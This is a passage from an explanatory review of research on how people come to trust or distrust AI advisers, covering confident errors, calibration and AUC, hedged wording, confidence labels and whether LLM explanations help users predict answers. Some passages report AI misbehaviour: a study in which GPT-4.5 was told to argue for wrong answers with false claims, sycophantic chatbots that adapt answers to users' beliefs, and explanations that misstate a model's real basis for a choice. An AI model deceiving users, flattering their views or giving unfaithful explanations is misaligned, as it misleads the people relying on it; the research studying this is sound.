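The Beta model produces a similar pattern. Suppose people treat a stated accuracy as if they had seen ten results. Someone who hears "90%" starts with a = 9 and b = 1, and someone who hears "60%" starts with a = 6 and b = 4. After both see 16 successes and 4 failures, they expect 83% and 73%, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10.

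But every group agreed with the model more often in the second half, including people who had heard "90%" or "95%" and, by the same reasoning, should have relied on it less after learning that it had scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had scored at least as well as it did, so nearly everyone learned that it was better at the task than they were.

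This may also explain why the model's errors caused no aversion. People saw the errors only as part of a score, shown next to their own lower score, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the algorithm's errors one forecast at a time. But Yin and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of feedback.

Seeing a model perform poorly can cancel the effect of a high stated accuracy, but does not always do so. In a second experiment, the model was right only 55% of the time in the first half. Once people knew this, those who had been told it was 90% accurate followed it no more than those who had been told 60%. In a third experiment, however, people who had been told 90% still followed a model with the same poor record more than people who had been told 50% did. Whatever accuracy they had been told, people in the third experiment who had seen the model do better in the first half switched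 to its answers more often in the second half, when its predictions were the same for everyone.

People are right to give weight to the results they see, because a developer's test data may differ from their own cases. But 20 results are a small sample. An AI that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 right. Yin and colleagues warn that an unlucky start may lead people to distrust an accurate model.

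### Recovery after confident errors

Some errors do more lasting damage to trust than the Beta model implies. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. The questions were invented, so players couldn't look up the answers. For each question, the AI showed its answer and how confident it was. Players judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

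One group played 60 rounds with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right: at least 45% for right answers and at most 55% for wrong ones. A second group had the same AI, except that it was always wrong in rounds 11 to 15, with at least 70% confidence. This group then bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group. Right answers given with low confidence damaged trust less than confident wrong answers did.

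The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements up to round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

In the Beta model, the gap between the groups should close as the AI behaves normally again. Suppose players start with a = 8 and b = 2, and count a success whenever the AI's confidence points the right way. Replacing five successes with five failures then lowers their expectation by 5 ÷ (10 + *n*) after *n* rounds. That is 20 percentage points after round 15 and 7 points after round 60. Counting failures double would make the gap larger, but it would still shrink. In the game, however, the gap in bets after five errors did not shrink.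 It was 1.2 cents up to round 40 and 1.5 cents afterwards.

After nine errors, players got much better at telling when the AI was right, but their bets hardly rose. A bet won or lost the same amount, so anyone more than 50% sure should have bet the full 10 cents to earn the most on average. Even players who saw no confident errors bet too little by this standard, and those who saw them gave up more money.

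Distrust also spread from one task to another. When the confident errors were all on mathematics questions or all on trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind of question and 0.5 cents on the other. A user who tracked the AI's accuracy separately for each kind would have lost no trust in the unaffected one. But the game took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer breaks between uses might weaken these reactions.

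People's trust in an AI with a good overall record may dip after a setback but still grow over time. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who learned the outcomes of their predictions generally trusted an AI more over time. But their trust fell just after they had relied on the AI and it had done worse than they would have alone, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate.

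Many people report that mistakes in everyday use haven't changed their trust. Among the ChatGPT users in Ryser and colleagues' survey, 49% said that made-up answers hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group hadn't known about the problem and probably lost their trust during the survey, when they saw an example. They may have received made-up answers before without noticing, in which case those answers couldn't have lowered their trust.

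### Advisers with perfect and terrible records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn about an AI when nobody tells them whether it was right. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard, and participants got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those five again.

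In the first three experiments, the adviser was an LLM, GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people ended up choosing its answer in that last conversation:

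| Experiment | Last question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | The one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | The same | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

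The figures for experiment 3 cover only people who had conversations, since the others received short hints. People relied more on the adviser with the better record when they got feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't, and the gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance. In the Beta model, someone who never learns the results has nothing to add to *a* or *b*, so their trust doesn't change.

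In experiment 3, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in the last conversation, whatever its record. Everyone who followed it gave up a right answer, which they had been 95% sure of on average. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but made them more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong (67% with feedback, 38% without). Trusting the good adviser was still a sensible strategy, because its record had been perfect until then.

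Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. In experiment 1, among people who disagreed with the adviser that was never right, the share it persuaded fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, reliance in experiment 2 showed no clear trend. But trust can probably also grow when it isn't already high. In experiments 1 and 2, the good adviser already persuaded at least 90% of people on the last question, so feedback could add little. Feedback made a large difference in experiment 3, where people were surer of their own answers.

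People could sometimes recognise bad advice without feedback. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet those who had resisted wrong answers were no more sceptical in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

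Even people who reached that conclusion didn't always act on it. In experiment 1, participants rated the adviser that was never right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still followed its advice on the last question. They also couldn't tell whether it was wrong by accident or on purpose.

### Static hints and human advisers

Half of the participants in experiment 3 saw one message from "The LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. The message gave an answer without reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the last question, while conversations persuaded 42%.

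With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people learned from a source's track record in much the same way whether it gave a bare hint or held a conversation. Jones and colleagues therefore suspect that conversation makes an LLM more persuasive without creating any special trust over time. But the track record had a slightly larger effect in conversations on a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, so the question is still open.

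Experiment 4 compared an LLM, this time GPT-5, with other participants acting as advisers. Everyone received feedback, and 263 people made the decisions. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, 90% followed an LLM that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that may be due to chance.

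Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an LLM, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a label, although this result looks like algorithm appreciation. Nearly all participants with an LLM adviser guessed correctly. Those with a human adviser were about evenly split between guessing human and AI, and they followed the advice about equally often whichever they guessed.

The advisers' messages probably mattered more. The LLM's were about four times as long. The human advisers often knew little about the questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own earlier answer. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. A good record may have helped them less because their explanations made them look unreliable. So the experiment compared an LLM with strangers who hadn't studied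 the subject, and people might respond quite differently to an expert such as a pharmacist.

The results may not carry over directly to ordinary use. An LLM that argues for a wrong answer to win an argument is different from one that makes an honest mistake, whose response might contain visible doubts or contradictions. Participants saw only four answers before the last question and earned nothing for being right. They also received either complete feedback or none, whereas a person who follows a chatbot's advice about a houseplant will have some idea within a month of whether it was good. Both LLMs are older than today's leading models, which may argue differently.

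### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

When people don't learn whether an AI was right, they can still notice whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied this by having people make predictions about speed dating without feedback. The model agreed with the usual answer in 40%, 70% or all of 20 cases where people tend to feel sure of their answer. The more often it had agreed with participants, the more they relied on it in ten later cases.

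In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. From then on, they based their reliance mostly on that accuracy, and earlier agreement with the model no longer made much difference. A third experiment showed that people also consider how sure they were when they agreed. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about lowered their reliance only if they had mostly agreed with the model on other cases they felt sure about, and had no effect if they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure of.

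This helps explain why Jones and colleagues' participants learned so little without feedback. Before the last question, each participant discussed two questions they had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. An adviser that was always right agreed with them on the first two, and one that was always wrong agreed with them on the other two. Jones and colleagues balanced the questions this way, so participants couldn't use agreement to tell which adviser was better. In earlier work by Pescetelli and Yeung, which they cite, people without feedback could use agreement to tell good advisers from bad ones. Agreement will be a better clue to an adviser's accuracy in a subject people know well, because more of their confident answers will be right.

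Agreement with an AI misleads people when both make the same error. Suppose the father from the earlier examples is sure of his answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about treating infections. He gets 80 right but misses the other 20 because he believes that antibiotics work against viruses. He asks two chatbots the same questions. Chatbot X shares his misconception and gets ten other questions wrong. Chatbot Y is right about antibiotics and gets only those ten wrong.

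| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
| Only the father right | 10 | 10 |
| Only the chatbot right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement with the father | 90% | 70% |
| Actual accuracy | 70% | 90% |

If the father starts with a = 8 and b = 2 and counts each agreement as a success, he will expect Chatbot X to be right 89% of the time and Chatbot Y 71% of the time. These estimates are almost exactly the wrong way round. He updated his beliefs sensibly, but his evidence was about how much each chatbot resembles him. More questions of the same kind would make him more certain without correcting the error.

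He also fails to learn from Chatbot Y. It is right in 20 of the 30 cases where they disagree, but he counts all 30 against it. Meanwhile, Chatbot X confirms his belief about antibiotics 20 times. If he knew he was right on only 80 questions, he could work out that a perfect chatbot would agree with him 80 times, so Chatbot X's 90 agreements must include some shared mistakes. But he is sure of all 100 answers, so he has no reason to do the calculation. If he learned each chatbot's overall accuracy, Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that he would rely mostly on that and choose Chatbot Y.

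## Can people tell from an answer's tone and stated confidence whether it is right?

When people don't find out whether an AI was right, they can judge it by how sure it sounds and by whether it agrees with them. How sure it sounds is a useful guide only if it sounds surer when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Two chatbots that are right 80% of the time

Suppose two chatbots each answer 400 questions about medicines and get 320 (80%) right. Chatbot P states 80% confidence every time. Chatbot Q states 95% confidence on 300 of the questions and gets 285 of those right. On the other 100, it states 35% confidence and gets 35 right. Both have perfect statistical calibration, because their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

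A pharmacist has time to check 100 of the answers. With Chatbot P she has to choose them at random, so she will find about 20 of the 80 errors. With Chatbot Q she can check the answers marked 35%, and she will find 65.

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

expected calibration error = Σ share of all answers in the bin × |average confidence − share right|

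This error is zero for both chatbots, so it can't show which one is more useful. Researchers need a measure of discrimination for that, such as the AUC that Vafa and colleagues used for BERT's predictions. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chatbot P's answers always tie, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For Chatbot Q, the right answer has higher confidence in 72% of pairs and ties in 26%, so its AUC is 0.85.

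A system can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If Chatbot Q stated confidence levels of 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 35%, its calibration error would rise from 0 to about 0.17, but its AUC would stay at 0.85. A pharmacist who had learned that "90%" was a bad sign could still tell which answers to check, while a new user would take the number literally and check nothing.

### What the model "knows" and what its readers think

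Chatbots seldom state their confidence as a number, so users have to judge from the wording whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For short trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

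| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | People reading the usual explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

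People could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than by guessing when they read the models' usual explanations, although the models' internal confidence was quite informative about which answers were right. People were also too confident in the answers to the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers included far more low-confidence questions than a normal sample would contain. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of a larger set, and participants had no way of knowing this.

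In a second experiment, other participants read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. The gap in AUC between people and models shrank by between a third and two thirds. This was a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between phrases that gave the best results on the same data. Averaging over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5 still gives an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the usual explanations.

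Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling whether an answer was right. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies used nine words to give only the answer and the model's confidence. People's AUC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is guessing), averaged 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, a difference that may be due to chance.

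Matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They knew little about the subjects, and when they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A doubtful tone is much less useful to people who can only guess than to people who can check the answer, for example by phoning a pharmacist.

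Steyvers and colleagues suggest two untested reasons why models sound surer than their internal confidence warrants. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after giving an answer, so the most probable continuation may be text that supports that answer.

### How much better the models' own signals could be

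Even if a chatbot's tone perfectly matched its internal confidence, users could only use tone to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as that confidence does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that LLMs can estimate their average error rate well but still be poor at telling which answers are wrong. It cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, which Farquhar and colleagues obtained in 2024 by asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. An AUC of 0.79 means that if a right answer and a wrong one are picked at random, the wrong one will look at least as trustworthy about a fifth of the time.

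In one scenario from the same work, a model is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence signal. If it withholds its least certain answers until only 5% of the remaining ones are wrong, it also withholds more than half of its right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, the user would get fewer than 400 answers, about 20 of them wrong. Most leading models rarely decline to answer, so they make many more errors. An AUC from 2024 may not apply to the newest models, but the trade-off will remain for any model whose confidence doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

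Models' stated confidence can be less accurate than their internal confidence. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, write that AI systems' ability to report their confidence accurately is still developing. They cite evidence that some models become more confident as a task gets harder, whereas people usually become less confident.

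### "I'm not sure, but…"

People react strongly to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings in a simulated trivia task. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Even similar phrases could have quite different effects, with people relying on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's".

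People are sensible to ignore nearly every answer that begins "I'm not sure" if the AI uses the phrase only when it is probably wrong. But in Steyvers and colleagues' best arrangement for GPT-3.5, answers began with the phrase whenever the model's internal confidence was 65% or lower. If a well-calibrated model used the phrase at 65% confidence, people who reacted as they did in the trivia task would reject nearly two right answers for every wrong one.

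*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. Participants could also use any other source.

| Group | Final answers that agreed with the AI's | Final answers that were right |
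|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI, half of its answers hedged with "It's not clear, but…" or similar | 78% | 68% |
| AI, half of its answers hedged with "I'm not sure, but…" or similar | 75% | 73% |

The first-person hedges made people significantly more accurate than unhedged answers did, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because they followed fewer wrong answers. But Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on hedged answers (76%) as on unhedged ones (74%). They searched the internet more often after a hedge, but the hedges also seem to have made them warier in general. That wariness helped because the AI was right only half the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it could easily make people less accurate.

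Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact language matters, but their evidence for preferring "I" is mixed. The difference in accuracy between the two hedged groups may be due to chance. Compared with unhedged answers within the same group, impersonal hedges lowered agreement by 14 percentage points and first-person hedges lowered it by 6. The first-person hedges clearly made people less willing to use the system again. Their willingness averaged 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4 in the group that saw impersonal hedges.

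In a more recent study, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people were more likely to accept wrong recommendations when the AI expressed high confidence and to reject accurate ones when it expressed low confidence. They also considered the AI more useful when its confidence was high. Developers who rely on user ratings therefore have a reason to make their products sound confident, although people in this experiment also valued well-calibrated confidence.

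### Labels and percentages

A chatbot can also show its confidence beside the answer. In June 2025, for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about house plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong but looked just as competent as the right ones. For example, one gave the usual starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Many screenshots indicated high or low confidence with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence accompanied by source icons.

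People who saw a confidence signal rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and wrong answers at 3.62. They also rated answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. The signals were unrelated to whether an answer was right, yet they affected ratings as much as correctness did, though neither effect was large. Even answers marked with low confidence scored well above the middle of the scale, whereas people had relied on almost none of the trivia answers that began "I'm not sure". A detailed answer may reassure people more than a small low-confidence label under it worries them.

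The experiment is weaker evidence about which kind of indicator is best. When Warren and colleagues compared indicators, they averaged the ratings of people who saw high and low confidence, so any opposite effects would partly cancel out. Confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages. The differences between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, which makes sense because they no longer had to guess. Trust then depended mainly on the result, rising by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale after a right answer and falling by 1.42 after a wrong one. The average fall was larger among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence.

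Each person saw only one answer, so nobody could learn whether the chatbot's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Such learning could matter a great deal in longer use. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, a few wrong answers stated confidently made people bet less for the rest of the session.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Calibrating scores so that answers marked "85%" are right 85% of the time won't help a user who thinks the score means the answer has been checked.

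In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways respondents checked its answers. They were more likely to look online or review its sources, which the next section discusses.

### When calibrated confidence misleads a careful user

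*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that people who have their own opinion can make worse decisions than the information allows, even when they understand a calibrated percentage perfectly.

Suppose a doctor is deciding which of 400 patients to treat. Before she sees how confident the AI is that the treatment will help each patient, she is doubtful about half of them and hopeful about the rest. Treating a patient who won't benefit is as bad as failing to treat one who would.

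| Doctor's own view | AI's confidence | Patients who would benefit, out of 100 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 40% | 10 | Don't treat |
| Doubtful | 60% | 80 | Treat |
| Hopeful | 40% | 70 | Treat |
| Hopeful | 60% | 40 | Don't treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because treatment would help 80 of the 200 patients it rates at 40% and 120 of the 200 it rates at 60%. The doctor's view is informative too, because treatment would help 110 of the patients she is hopeful about and 90 of the others. But among the patients she is hopeful about, treatment is less likely to help those the AI rates at 60% than those it rates at 40%. This could happen if some scans contain a misleading mark that raises both her hopes and the AI's confidence.

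The best decisions would be right for 300 patients, but they would require a doctor who is hopeful about a patient to treat if the AI rates the patient at 40% and refuse if it rates the patient at 60%. A doctor who takes higher confidence as a better sign won't do that. Her best option is to refuse only the patients whom she both doubts and sees rated at 40%, which is right for 280.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use "rational" narrowly, to describe a decision-maker who never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the AI's increases. A doctor with records for each combination of confidence levels could follow the table, and it would be odd to call her irrational. But few people keep such records, and with many confidence levels they would need a great many cases. The theorem shows that situations like the one in the table exist even when the AI's confidence is the exact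 probability given all the information the AI has, but it doesn't show how common they are.

To avoid the problem, the AI's confidence has to fit the user's, so that whenever both are at least as high in one case as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this human-alignment and prove that it allows someone who is rational in their sense to make the best decisions. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition. In the table, it is 40 percentage points, because when the AI gives 60%, the likelihood of the outcome drops from 80% with the doubtful doctor to 40% with the hopeful one.

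One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The AI would then show the doctor 10% or 80% when she is doubtful and 70% or 40% when she is hopeful, and she could simply treat whenever the number was above 50%. But the AI would need her opinion first.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. Each player saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied how well its confidence matched the players' own by influencing which cards the players saw. The maximum alignment error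 was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two.

When their first guess wasn't the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often. But these groups had also seen different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing people whose first guesses were equally good.

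A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison, because its players saw cards chosen in the same way as in the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's confidence recalibrated to fit the players' own. Recalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the player's first guess had been the best one, but weak otherwise. Alignment therefore seems to help, but recalibration has so far produced only a small improvement, in a game where the researchers knew the exact odds.

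### Speed, fluency, warmth and agreement

People judge an AI's confidence even when it expresses none. In seven experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, with 52 to 113 people each, participants watched a person or an AI make decisions and rated how confident it seemed. In the first, the person or AI had to find a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. Both behaved identically, but participants thought the AI was more confident. The same happened with general knowledge questions and, to a lesser extent, with recognising emotions. In the last experiment, the researchers changed what participants believed about the agents' abilities, and the results suggest that such beliefs cause the AI to seem more confident.

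HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants also thought an agent was more confident when it answered quickly. This is a reasonable way to judge people, who tend to be quick when a question is easy for them. But in two of the experiments, Colombatto and Fleming drew the agents' response times at random around a quarter of a second, so a faster answer was no more likely to be right. A chatbot's speed can likewise depend on the length of its reply or how busy the servers are.

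A slow answer can make a good impression too. In a 2026 experiment, Tan and Nov had 240 people use a chatbot for common office tasks. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, a short pause could make a response feel more thoughtful even though the model hadn't changed. This doesn't contradict the finding that fast answers seem confident, because confidence and thoughtfulness are different impressions. But if fast and slow answers can both make a good impression, users can't learn much from speed about whether an answer is right.

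Fluency is a better sign that a person is right than that an LLM is. Someone who doesn't know a subject will often hesitate or misuse its terms, but an LLM can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the wrong answers were all fluent, and people thought them nearly as accurate as the right ones. But the researchers didn't vary fluency by itself, so it isn't clear how much of this was due to fluency.

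A friendly tone may be an even worse guide to whether an answer is right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that training language models to be warm made them less reliable. Users who choose the friendlier of two chatbots because it seems more trustworthy could therefore end up with the less accurate one. The finding doesn't mean that a given chatbot's warmest answers are its least reliable.

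In the previous section, a chatbot's agreement misled the father because the chatbot happened to share his misconception. Agreement can also mislead when a chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it adapts its answers to what the user seems to believe. Suppose the father is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a chatbot on 90, and their errors are independent. If he doesn't reveal his answers, they will agree on 74 questions and both be right on 72 of those, so an answer they share is 97% likely to be right. If he does reveal them, and the chatbot switches to his answer in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, they will agree on 87 questions and be right on 76 of those, or 87%. If it always switches, they will agree on all 100 and be right on 80, the same number he got right alone.

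## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

An answer's tone is a weak guide to whether the answer is correct, partly because tone has little to do with how the AI reached it. An explanation seems more useful. If a chatbot gives its reasons for recommending a dose of paracetamol for a child, the child's father can judge whether those reasons are good. He may also learn how the chatbot will handle his next question about children's medicines.

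The hope that explanations help people predict what an AI will do is separate from the hope that they help people notice when it is wrong. For example, someone who learns that a model prices flats purely by floor area can predict its prices exactly and still overlook an absurd one.

### Predicting the next answer

Simulatability is people's ability to predict a model's output. To test whether explanations improve it, researchers show people a model's answer, with or without an explanation, and ask them to predict the model's answer to a new or altered question. The question has to be different because an explanation usually reveals the answer it explains.

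Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to explanations written by LLMs. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, it is right about penguins, but the reader has predicted the wrong answer because of its explanation. In a real case, GPT-4 explained that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. When the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

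For each explanation, the researchers had LLMs write related questions, and human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. Explanations implied an answer to fewer than 60% of the yes-or-no factual questions. The share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, called precision, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. It made no clear difference whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

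Annotators also rated how factually correct and logical each explanation was. They agreed with one another moderately well (about 0.38), but their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). Convincing explanations were no better a guide to the model's other answers than unconvincing ones. Chen and colleagues point out that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations a better guide.

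Both models are now old, and the test had no comparison group that predicted without explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison, though they also used GPT-4. Their 28 volunteers predicted its yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. But the volunteers became much surer of their predictions, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

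The volunteers' written comments suggest why. An explanation helped when it included a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. It didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition that was missing from the explanation. Persuasive details also sometimes misled people. For example, one volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

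Explanations from more recent models seem more helpful, although LLMs, rather than people, made the predictions in these tests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other LLMs then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

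A gain of 6 points means more if there was little room for improvement, so the researchers also calculated how much of the possible gain the explanations delivered:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors improve from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalized gain is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Normalized gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The average gain across models was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

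Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so a preference for saving women would explain them better than the stated principle does.

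These results show that recent models' explanations contain useful information, but people may not extract it as well as LLMs do. In Hong and Roth's tests, explanations improved LLM judges' accuracy by about 15 to 30 percentage points and the volunteers' accuracy by only 2 points. The judges could decline to answer, so some of their gain may have come from guessing more often.

### A clear model with hidden mistakes

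Even if people can predict a model perfectly, they may not notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some people saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model varied.

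In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw how the two-feature model worked were best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, since on ordinary apartments it did better than the people using it.

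At the end, the researchers showed people two apartments that the model badly overpriced. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. One apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $1.05 million for bathrooms. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices. For the other apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections didn't differ significantly in size in either experiment.

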